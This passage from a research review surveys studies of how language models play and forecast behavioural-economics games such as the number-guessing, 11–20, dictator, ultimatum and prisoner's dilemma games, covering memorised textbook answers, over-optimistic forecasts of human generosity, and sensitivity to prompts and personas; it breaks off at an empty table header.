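A model may guess close to 0 because it expects other players to reason very well, or because it recognizes a famous game and gives the textbook solution. Only the first would be idealization, and only if the expectation is mistaken. Errors in arithmetic are a less likely cause, because all six models that Kader and Lee tested gave appropriate replies in the standard game when told what the other players had chosen.

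The simplest test is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, what average it expects. Suppose it guesses 3 when the target is two thirds of the average. If it forecasts an average of 37, the guess doesn't reflect its forecast. If it forecasts 4 or 5, it does overestimate how rational people are. Alekseenko and colleagues collected explanations but not separate forecasts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies this kind of test to other games, measuring what models infer about their opponents from both the models' answers and their internal activity.

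GPT-4o classified the models' explanations of their guesses. It judged that Llama 4 Maverick had reasoned all the way to the equilibrium in 487 of its 800 explanations, but Claude Sonnet 4 in only 16. Claude usually stopped after a few steps, as people do. Llama's very low guesses therefore look more like the textbook solution, although a written explanation may not reflect how a model arrived at its number.

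Another way to test whether models have memorized the answer 0 is to change their opponents, since a memorized answer should stay the same. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models to play with a fraction of two thirds against humans or other AI models. For 21 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. Kim interprets this gap as the models ranking themselves as more rational than humans. A guess of 20 is the best response to an average of 30, which is close to the first-year students' average of 29 and not far below the average of 37 among Nagel's undergraduates. These models apparently had fairly realistic expectations of human players, but they may have memorized those too, since accounts of the game often report what people guess as well as the equilibrium.

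Alekseenko and colleagues also disguised the game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. Most results changed little, but Llama 4 Maverick averaged exactly 0 in 10 of the 16 versions. These results are weak evidence against recall, because the rules still referred to a fraction of the average and a model could easily have recognized the game.

Kader and Lee made a more revealing change by raising the fraction to four thirds. Each step of reasoning then raises the guess, from 50 to 67 to 89, and the equilibrium is 100. All six models did much worse. By Kader and Lee's estimate, o1-preview fell from 4.4 steps of reasoning to about 1, and Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode on fell from 4 to none. By the same method, they estimated that human players took close to zero steps in both games, so people had no comparable drop. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had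 mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down.

Models also appear to recall answers in other games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models were perfectly accurate on textbook games such as the prisoner's dilemma but much less accurate on newly generated ones. In games with two options per player, adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the success rate from 34% to 10%, which suggests that the models copied a pattern rather than calculating.

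Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, builds a general theory on this idea. He argues that models retrieve the standard solutions of famous games, whereas people depart from those solutions because their ability to calculate is limited. The theory fits Llama 4 Maverick's guesses well, but it is harder to reconcile with the models that change their guesses for different opponents. It is also harder to reconcile with Teo's own survey of earlier studies, in which models share money more equally than people do and so end up further from the self-interested solution.

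### The 11–20 game

A model is less likely to recall a less famous game. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) had two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each player receives what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, a player who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on.

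In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave the same instructions to eight models, 1,000 times each. The table compares GPT-4's requests with those of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 economics students and with the equilibrium, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities.

| Request | Level | People | Equilibrium | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
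| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% | 0% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% | 100% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% | 0% |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% | 0% |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| 11–14 | 6–9 | 13% | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3 Opus also asked for 19 almost every time, and Claude 3 Sonnet for 20. GPT-3.5 spread its requests more widely than people did. No model's distribution matched the human one. Against these students, asking for 17 would have earned the most, an average of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels. Asking for 19, as GPT-4 did, would have earned an average of 20.2.

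If GPT-4's choice reflects a belief, it expected the other player to ask for 20 without thinking any further, which underestimates people's reasoning instead of idealizing it. But the choice may not reflect a belief. GPT-4 explained that it wanted to avoid losses, yet it still chose 19 in a variant where every number below 20 had the same guaranteed payment. When Gao and colleagues gave the instructions in Chinese, it switched almost entirely to 20. In some of its explanations, Claude 3 Opus reversed the rule, saying that the bonus was for asking for more than the other player.

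Gao and colleagues also asked the models to recite the rules of both games, 100 times each. The models were right 75 to 100% of the time for the number-guessing game and almost never for the 11–20 game. This supports the idea that familiarity explains some of their sophistication in the number-guessing game. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the prompt called the number-guessing game the "2/3 Guessing Game", which gives away part of the rules. Reciting the rules also doesn't prove that a model is repeating a remembered solution.

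Reasoning models did not consistently do better in the 11–20 game. In Kader and Lee's tests, o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly chose 20, 19 or seemingly random numbers, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned at least as deeply as people. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) sets up a harder test with 1,480 variations of the game, which change the range of permitted requests, the size of the bonus and the rule for earning it. It includes more than 4,000 human choices, so researchers can compare models with people on games whose solutions the models are unlikely to have seen.

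## Forecasting how much people give in dictator games

Dictator games are simpler to forecast than the number-guessing game because the result depends only on what the dictator wants. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) chose them for this reason in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*. They gave chatbots the instructions from 108 dictator experiments and compared the chatbots' forecasts with what the participants did. In the standard version, GPT-4 predicted that people would give away 42% on average, but they gave 31%.

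### From a written answer to an average

The instructions came from 38 articles, some unpublished, reporting experiments in 12 countries. In 94 experiments, dictators could give any part of their money. In eight, they could also take money from the recipient, and in six, they had to give everything or nothing.

Capraro and colleagues began each prompt with the instructions the participants had read. They then asked GPT-4 to imagine 1,000 people living in the country where the experiment took place and to estimate, with a margin of error, how many would make each choice. They deleted the conversation after each experiment so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

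In one American experiment, the dictator opens an envelope containing ten $1 bills, keeps as many as they like and leaves the rest for an anonymous stranger. The table shows GPT-4's answer and how to calculate an average from it.

| Choice | People out of 1,000 | Average share given | Added to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 200 | 0% | 0 points |
| Leave less than half | 300 | 25% | 7.5 points |
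| Split equally | 350 | 50% | 17.5 points |
| Leave more than half | 100 | 75% | 7.5 points |
| Leave everything | 50 | 100% | 5 points |

Two of these categories cover several amounts, and Capraro and colleagues spread the people in each one evenly across its amounts. The 300 who leave less than half are therefore counted as 75 people each at $1, $2, $3 and $4, who give 25% on average. Adding up the last column gives a forecast of 37.5%.

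The participants in this experiment gave 44.9%, so GPT-4's forecast was too low. The researchers' results list a forecast of 43.2% for the same experiment, which differs from the printed answer but is also too low. This example is unusual because most of the forecasts were too high.

### The standard game

Across the 94 standard experiments, GPT-4 forecast that people would give an average of 42.4% of the money, but they gave 30.6%. It overestimated giving in 74 of the experiments. For 41 experiments, Capraro and colleagues could also compare the full range of choices.

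| Choice | GPT-4's forecast | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Give half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Give everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |
| Give another amount | 40.4% | 30.9% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that choices would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it got the sizes of all three clusters wrong. It predicted too many people giving everything, which alone would raise average giving in its forecast by 13 points, and too few equal splits, which would lower it by 5.

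GPT-4 idealized people in a surprising way. It predicted too few equal splits and far too many people who give everything away. Niszczota and Antoniou's participants rated an equal split as more appropriate than any larger gift, so a model that based its predictions on this norm would have predicted too many equal splits.

The result for equal splits is less secure than the one for full giving. In a Finnish experiment with €16, GPT-4 predicted that 250 people out of 1,000 would give €5 to €9, and described this group as giving about half. The researchers spread these people evenly over that range, so only about 63 counted as giving 50%. Capraro and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 11 experiments in which GPT-4's categories didn't fit steps of 10%, and the results hardly changed. But the remaining answers could also contain broad categories, as the one about the envelope does.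 This problem is less likely to affect the result for full giving, which has its own category in both the Finnish and envelope answers.

GPT-4's forecasts also failed to distinguish the experiments in which people gave more from those in which they gave less. Capraro and colleagues list the forecast and the actual average for each experiment, and across the standard games the correlation between the two is about zero. GPT-4 missed by about 15 points on average. A forecaster who always answered 28%, Engel's average, would have missed by about 7 points.

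Some of GPT-4's largest errors are on experiments from a single article by Kuang and Bicchieri, which contributed 16. Seven of these carry the label "social norm" and wording such as "should", "appropriate" or "the right thing". For these seven, GPT-4 forecast that people would give 72% on average, but they gave 27%, slightly less than in the control version. GPT-4 seems to have greatly overestimated how closely people would follow a stated norm. Excluding all 16 experiments lowers its average overestimate in the standard game only from about 12 points to about 9.

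### Taking money, and changing only the verb

In the eight experiments that also let dictators take money, the average gift was minus 16.7%, so dictators took more than they gave. GPT-4 forecast a gift of 17.6%, though it correctly predicted that the option to take would reduce giving. It predicted that 56% of people would give something, down from 77% in the standard game, and that 9% would split equally, down from 24%.

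In two versions of an experiment by the economist John List, GPT-4's error was larger when dictators could take more money. When they could take $1, they gave 7% on average, and GPT-4 forecast 16%. When they could take $5, they took about 50%, but GPT-4 forecast that they would give 32%.

The six all-or-nothing games differ only in the verb that describes the choice. In one version people choose whether to "donate" the money, and in another whether to "steal" it. The payoffs are identical, so leaving the money alone in the "steal" version has the same result as handing it over in the "donate" version. The table shows the share of people who made the altruistic choice.

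| Verb | GPT-4's forecast | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 36.9% | 5.0% |
| Give | 32.5% | 8.5% |
| Donate | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| Demand | 37.5% | 14.5% |
| Take | 40.0% | 15.5% |
| Steal | 55.0% | 29.5% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that people would be most reluctant to "steal", but not that "boost" would produce the least altruism. Its forecasts have a correlation of about 0.91 with the actual shares, mostly because of "steal", but each is 22 to 32 percentage points too high. These games provide the study's cleanest evidence of the bias because they had only two possible choices, which left the researchers no broad categories to spread, and because the researchers averaged eight answers for each verb.

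### Other explanations for the high forecasts

A forecaster with no idea what people will do might spread them evenly over the possible choices. That would predict an average gift of 50% in the standard game and 50% altruists in the all-or-nothing games. Both figures are well above what people do, so a vague forecast would look like an optimistic one. Vagueness probably contributes to GPT-4's error but can't fully explain it, because an even spread over the 11 steps from 0 to 100% would put 9% of people at giving everything, and GPT-4 put 22% there.

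Capraro and colleagues also checked whether the error depended on what GPT-4 could have read. Its training data ended in 2021, so it might have seen the results of older experiments. It still overestimated giving in the 69 standard experiments that were online before then, forecasting 39.9% when people gave 29.2%. In the 60 standard experiments from English-speaking countries, it forecast 42.9% and people gave 30.7%, so translated instructions don't explain the error. The researchers found no significant effect of the length of the instructions, the fame of the article or the use of students as participants.

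A more serious limitation is the small number of models. Capraro and colleagues also tried Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, but neither could do the task reliably. Bard confused the dictator game with the ultimatum game and gave numbers that added up to far more than 1,000 people. When the researchers pointed this out, it produced another wrong total.

The published version of the study, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), uses 106 sets of instructions and adds GPT-4o. It reports that both GPT models underestimated selfishness and overestimated altruism, which it calls an "optimistic bias". Its summary no longer mentions equal splits, which is another reason to put less weight on the earlier finding about them.

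Both models come from the same company and are now old, so the study is weak evidence about current ones. The benchmark is public, so researchers can give newer models the same instructions. Capraro and colleagues suggest the bias could come from the training text or from preference training, but they didn't test either explanation.

### What people expect dictators to give

Capraro and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same forecasts, but human guesses from other dictator experiments give a rough comparison. In *Humans expect generosity* (Brañas-Garza, Rodríguez-Lara and Sánchez, 2017), 205 people made 255 guesses about how much a dictator had given. Some guessers were recipients about to get the money, some were dictators guessing about others, and some were outsiders with nothing at stake in the game. In most conditions, the dictator had €10 to divide, and a guesser earned €5 for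 naming the exact gift and €1 for being off by €1.

The most common guess was an equal split, and 60% of guesses were for a gift of at least 40%. In most conditions, only about 10 to 15% of people guessed that the dictator had given nothing. Very few guessed more than half.

These guesses were fairly accurate. In four of the six conditions, they didn't differ significantly from the real gifts, although 50 guesses per condition could have been too few to detect moderate errors. People guessed too high in the other two. One was an experiment in Mexico with unusually high stakes of 200 pesos, enough to buy 25 beers at a local canteen. In the other, the dictators had made their decisions in an earlier experiment and were not in the room. Dictators gave less in both cases, but people's guesses stayed about the same.

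Like GPT-4, people therefore don't adjust their guesses enough for circumstances that change how much dictators give. Their median guess was 40% in five of the six conditions, which is also close to GPT-4's average forecast of 42%. The clearest difference is that people rarely expect a dictator to give more than half, while GPT-4 expected more than a fifth of dictators to give everything. So it is hard to explain this part of GPT-4's error as a copy of what people expect of each other.

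The comparison is loose, though, because each person guessed a single gift, while GPT-4 forecast a whole population. Suppose someone believes that 30% of dictators give nothing, 40% give half and the rest are scattered in between. Their best guess under this payment rule is probably half, even though they have a realistic view of how many people are selfish. A fair test would show people the 108 sets of instructions and ask them the same question about 1,000 people that GPT-4 was asked.

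People overestimate how much more generous women are than men, a well-documented error in human forecasts. *Gender differences in altruism* (2016) asked people to predict the gifts of dictators whose gender they knew. Both men and women judged men's gifts correctly but overestimated women's. Women did give more than men, but by less than people expected. *Believed gender differences in social preferences* (Exley, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) covered a much larger set of studies, with 8,979 participants in total. People expected women to be more generous or cooperative in dictator games, ultimatum games, prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, among others, but there was little or no real difference between men and women.

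### Generosity across countries

The benchmark covers too few countries to show whether the bias is universal. Outside English-speaking countries, Germany has the most standard experiments, with 20. GPT-4's forecasts there were about 13 points too high on average, close to the 12 points for English-speaking countries. Only three standard experiments come from outside Europe, North America and Australia: two from India and one from Turkey. For these, GPT-4 forecast 31% on average and people gave 33%. Three experiments are far too few to show that the bias disappears in such countries, but they are a reason not to assume it holds everywhere.

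The Global Preference Survey, described in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), is a much broader source of human data, covering 80,000 people in 76 countries. It measures altruism with two questions: people rate from 0 to 10 how willing they are to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and they say how much of an unexpected sum of money they would donate.

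*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* repeats the survey with eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. For each of about 70,000 real respondents, the model had to answer the survey questions in the local language as a person of the same age, gender, country and self-rated mathematical ability, so it was simulating respondents rather than forecasting their answers.

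The models' answers matched real respondents' answers only modestly and matched the differences between countries poorly. GPT-4o reproduced 13 of 35 published findings about countries, such as the link between a country's wealth and its people's patience, and GPT-4o mini reproduced one. The errors tended to be smaller for richer countries. Differences between countries are hard to reproduce partly because they are fairly small. Falk and colleagues found that people differ more within countries than between them.

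These results don't show whether the models overestimate people's generosity in every country. The study relies mainly on correlations and absolute differences, which don't show whether a prediction is too high or too low. Researchers would need to report whether the average simulated donation in each country was higher or lower than the average donation people made.

In the simulated survey, all eight models exaggerated the difference in altruism between women and men. For GPT-4o, the gap was 0.43 standard deviations larger than in the human survey. People make a similar error about women's generosity, so the models may have learned a common stereotype from human writing.

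The models' answers also varied much less than people's. On average, their altruism scores within a country took only a tenth as many different values as people's did, although the way the survey fills in missing answers probably inflates the human number. DeepSeek V3 gave every simulated person in Botswana the same altruism score. In *General Social Agents* (2025), a model made the choice in six dictator games with two options each. It strongly favoured the same option in nearly all of them, while people were usually divided.

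A model that matched the survey perfectly could still overestimate generosity, because the survey records what people say they would do. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, tested the questions on almost 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Many of the answers correlated significantly with choices for real money, but a correlation doesn't show that people give as much as they say they would.

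## Models standing in for players in bargaining and cooperation games

Unlike survey questions about generosity, bargaining games require players to consider what someone else will accept, and repeated games let them react to how others have treated them. Some researchers have models simulate human participants in such games. Others have the models play as themselves, which gives only indirect evidence of what the models would predict about people.

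### Ultimatum offers above half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models make offers in the ultimatum game. The models either played as themselves or advised a human player, and Araujo and Uhlig never asked them to act as a human. The other player was a person or another AI model, and the sum to be split was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000.

The table shows each model's average offer across all these versions, followed by its offer in the version closest to human experiments, in which the model advises a person who faces another person. The figures for that version are calculated from the published regression for a stake of about $300. The last column shows the average lowest share that each model gave as acceptable when it took the responder's side.

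| Model | Average offer | Offer when advising a person against a person | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 68% | 63% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 44% | 18% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion version) | 33% | 48% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 3% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 4% | under 1% |

People offer about 40% on average, and some models offer more while others offer less. The smaller Llama and Mistral offer more than half, which is hard to explain as self-interest. A proposer with $10 who offers $6 instead of $5 loses $1 whenever the responder would have accepted $5, so the higher offer pays only if more than a fifth of responders would refuse an equal split. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' collection of experiments, people refused only about 16% of all offers, including the very low ones. Fairness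 doesn't explain offers above half either, because the usual norm is an equal split, which is also the most common human offer.

The models' written explanations mostly give refusal as the main risk. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI model. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its number. As responders, the models would also accept less than they offered as proposers. The larger Llama offered 44% on average but would have accepted 10%.

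Offers depended heavily on the size of the stake and on whether the recipient was a person or an AI. Each tenfold increase in the stake lowered the average offer by 5 to 13 percentage points in four models, raised it by 6 points in Gemma and made no clear difference in GPT-5 mini. Four models offered a person 7 to 27 points more than they offered an AI, while Gemma offered a person 24 points less.

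The larger Llama offered about 70 points more when it played for itself than when it advised someone. The rules and possible responders were the same, so most of its generosity depended on whose money it was dividing. However, even as advisers, the smaller Llama and Mistral recommended giving away more than 60%, which would have cost a real proposer money.

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that preference training made some models too accommodating. They tested no base models, so their experiment can't separate the effect of preference training from other causes.

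### Simulated proposers with high stakes

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models simulate participants by telling them to respond "as if you are human". The human data come from an experiment in villages in Northeast India, where 458 proposers divided sums of 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages.

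The original instructions included the self-interested argument for low offers and advice to proposers to offer as little as possible. The villagers offered 19% on average, about half the usual figure. Their average is the right comparison for models that received the same advice.

Polachek and colleagues also wrote a dictator version of the instructions and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. The table gives averages over all five stakes.

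| Model | Given in the dictator game | Offered in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o offered more than the villagers at every stake the villagers faced. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always offered less, and the other four models offered more at some stakes and less at others. The exact versions of two models are uncertain, because the appendix lists Opus 4.1 with the identifier for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with the identifier for GPT-5.

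Only five models offered more when the other player could refuse. GPT-4 gave away about half its money in the dictator game, where refusal was impossible, and less than a quarter in the ultimatum game, where it was possible. Polachek and colleagues conclude that half the models fail to grasp the strategic difference between the games. The instructions may be partly responsible, though. Both versions recommend the lowest possible amount, but the ultimatum version also argues that the responder will accept it. A model that follows this argument would offer less in the ultimatum game. No people played the dictator game with these instructions, so we don't know whether they would have reacted the same way.

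DeepSeek-R1 made low offers despite having roughly the right figures for human behaviour, so a simulated choice can differ from what people do even when the model has that information. In two published examples of its reasoning, it cited that proposers usually offer 30 to 40% and that people often refuse less than 20%, then weighed this against the advice to offer one rupee. Both examples seem to end with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20, but the model's most common offer overall was one rupee.

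The researchers also tested a prompt that repeated, just before the answer, the instruction to respond as a human. The repetition added no information, but it raised Kimi K1.5's average offer by about 30 points, Claude Opus 4.1's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average offer fell by 7 points, and the model offered exactly 30% every time. Telling the models that they already had 493 rupees lowered the offers of four models by 9 to 15 points, whereas prior earnings had no significant effect on the villagers' offers.

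As the stake rose, the villagers' average offer fell from 24% to 12% of the stake. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers also fell steadily, but they were close to zero throughout.

### Dictator games with system prompts and personas

In a dictator game, the recipient can't refuse the offer, so the player dividing the money has no refusal to fear. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play as themselves and divide money with another participant. They used ten neutral wordings of the task so that the result wouldn't depend on any one phrasing.

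Most models typically split the money equally, while people keep more than two thirds on average. When models did not split it equally, they usually gave away more than half. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and kept the larger share more often than the others did. GPT-4's forecasts of people's choices were also too generous, but they included too few equal splits.

Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference. The much longer prompts from the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini was especially erratic. It gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share as the sum grew, while people tend to give a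 smaller one.

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) had ten models simulate people in a dictator game. Each model played 10,000 times as a person with a randomly chosen age, gender, income, occupation and personality type. Both players started with the same amount, and the dictator could share an extra sum or, in some versions, take money from the other player.

Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half, as people's do, but more tightly. Ma cites Engel's finding that 36% of people give nothing, 17% give half and 5% give everything. The remaining 42% or so give some other amount, which most of the models rarely did.

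The personas didn't reliably make the models behave more like people. In the two largest Llama 3.1 models, education, income and gender changed giving in the directions found in human studies, but GPT-4o didn't match the human pattern on any of the demographic traits. The results for some small models are also based on few answers, because Ma excluded answers with wrong arithmetic. This left 5% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, compared with 96% of GPT-4o's.

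Giving models an explicit character has a stronger but still limited effect. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to be greedy, fair or selfless in an ultimatum game with up to five rounds of offers. The models nearly always chose strategies that suited the character, but the greedy and selfless players ended up with less extreme splits than the researchers expected, such as at least 70% for a greedy proposer. The researchers suspect that preference training holds models back from extremes. They set the expected shares themselves as rough standards, so the size of the shortfall is hard to judge.

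### Ten rounds with copies of the same model

Repeated games test whether a model adjusts to the other players as people do. In August 2026, Bin Tareaf ran the SILICA benchmark on twelve models with downloadable weights, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each model played with copies of itself, and every player had a plain persona, so the setup is closer to simulating people than to having the model play as itself.

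In the public goods game, with the usual four players and ten rounds, eleven models completed enough games to analyse. In the first round, eight of them contributed close to half of their endowment, as people do, within 10 percentage points. None matched people in the last round. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, including Gemma 2 9B, which rose from 50% to 99%. Three didn't change, and only Qwen3-32B declined, from 15% to 0%.

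The human value for the last round is uncertain, but the ten models that didn't decline all ended at 48% or higher, well above even the higher human estimate of about 27%.

Cooperation can decline even when the players are copies of each other. Bin Tareaf ran a simple program that bases its contribution on what others have given, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7% in the same game. Cooperation also declines among some language models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) varied the players' personality and language. Cooperation by three models started at roughly 40 to 60% and fell over ten rounds, faster with prompts in Vietnamese than in English.

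When people can pay to punish others in a public goods game, contributions usually rise. In SILICA, the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare with and without it. Most models paid to punish, but being punished didn't lead them to contribute more, and contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ten of the twelve models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%. None fell within Bin Tareaf's human range of 20 to 50%. That range is a doubtful standard for ten rounds with the same partner, since people can cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Even so, five of the twelve models cooperated in every round, which is clearly unlike an average group of people.

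### Small changes to the prompt

These cooperation rates can depend on details unrelated to the game. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 40 percentage points. Such large effects were unusual. Only 8 of 71 comparisons showed a significant change when the prompt presented the same information in another form.

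Changing the content of the prompt mattered more often, in 56 of 111 comparisons. With a self-interested persona, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B went from cooperating in every round to never cooperating. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points. A researcher could therefore report that this model always cooperates or almost never does, depending on whether the prompt asks for reasoning.

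Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better choice in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B then cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end makes sense in the ordinary game because the partner can no longer retaliate, but here it only loses the player points. This suggests the model was repeating a familiar pattern.

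### Responders who face a low offer

In most ultimatum experiments with copies of one model, the responder sees only the offers that the same model makes. If the model always offers half, researchers can't see how it would respond to a low offer. Bin Tareaf avoided this problem by showing every responder the same offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, twenty times each.

The game had two versions. In the standard version, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, and people's refusals can reflect anger at unfairness. In the other version, a responder who refuses gets 40 points, so even a purely selfish player should refuse any offer below 40.

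Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model in the benchmark with special training in reasoning, set its threshold at 40 points. It refused offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-14B correctly raised its threshold, but only from 25 to 33 points. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 points to 10 when it should have raised it.

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even an offer of 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. The model may not have responded to the payoffs, so its acceptances are not clear evidence of generosity towards the proposer. Two other models made the opposite mistake and refused nearly every offer in the standard game.

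In the second version, Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although refusing them would have paid more. People in the standard game typically start accepting offers at about a third of the money. The model seems to have applied this learned pattern to a game where it no longer made sense.

### Partners who stay and partners who change

People cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) tested whether five small models reproduce this. The prompt had each model simulate a person, describing it as "a human decision-maker", but also instructed it to choose only to maximize its total points.

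The human data come from an earlier experiment with 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Under both conditions, Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, and Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B cooperated more than 87% of the time. Phi, a small Microsoft model, differed from people in the opposite direction, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones. No model's cooperation fell by more than 5 points when partners changed, compared with about 28 points for people.

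The study is weak evidence about how models react to exploitation, because their partners rarely exploited them. Qwen always cooperated and earned 300 points in 100 rounds, which was possible only if its partner always cooperated too. Constant cooperation worked well for Qwen compared with people, who averaged 212 points with fixed partners and 157 with changing ones. Against a partner who always defected, the same strategy would have earned nothing, and the partner would have earned 400 points.

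Gao and Raffo also appear to have run each model only once per condition. This matters little for Qwen, which never varied, but makes the smaller differences for Phi and Llama uncertain.

### A close match in one-shot games

In some comparisons, models do not cooperate more than people do. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had three small models play 121 one-shot games as themselves, with only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. More than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played the same games.

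In each game, two players earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got between 0 and 10 points and the other got between 5 and 15. Some combinations of payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, while in others cooperating is best whatever the other player does. To match people across all the games, a model has to respond to the payoffs.

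| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Llama's choices were closer to people's than the Nash equilibrium was, and it cooperated slightly less than people on average. Its typical error was still about 18 percentage points per game, compared with about 31 for the equilibrium. Qwen followed the equilibrium, and Mistral cooperated much more than people.

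How closely Llama matched people depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked for only the label of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern became clear after they guided the model through the payoffs step by step and used Qwen to filter out answers with faulty logic. People make such mistakes too, so it is not obvious that removing those answers should make a simulation more human. The researchers have published Llama's predictions for 320 new games in advance, and testing people on these games would show whether the method works beyond the original ones.

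In the repeated games, Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 94% of the time in SILICA, and Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both SILICA and Gao and Raffo's study. But Qwen was the most selfish of the eight dictators in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment. It is therefore misleading to describe either model as simply generous or rational.

Repetition can explain some of this, because cooperating now may encourage a partner to cooperate later, but it can't explain why Qwen also cooperated in the final round. The answer format may also matter. Gao and Raffo allowed only a single-letter answer, while Cera Palatsi and colleagues had the models work through the payoffs first.

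### Larger models and partners who defect

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers, all playing as themselves. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites a human average of 37% for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, near the middle of this range.

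Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 57% in Gemini 3 in Google's Flash series.

Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable. The 16 mostly cheaper models played both each other and fixed programs, while the nine frontier models played only the programs, once per combination. Claude's frontier models cooperated about 30 percentage points more often than its cheaper Haiku models, but part of that gap could come from the different opponents.

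Some of the programs always defected and others copied the model's last move, so this study shows how models respond when a partner defects. The table gives the share of rounds in which a model cooperated, depending on its partner's previous move.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
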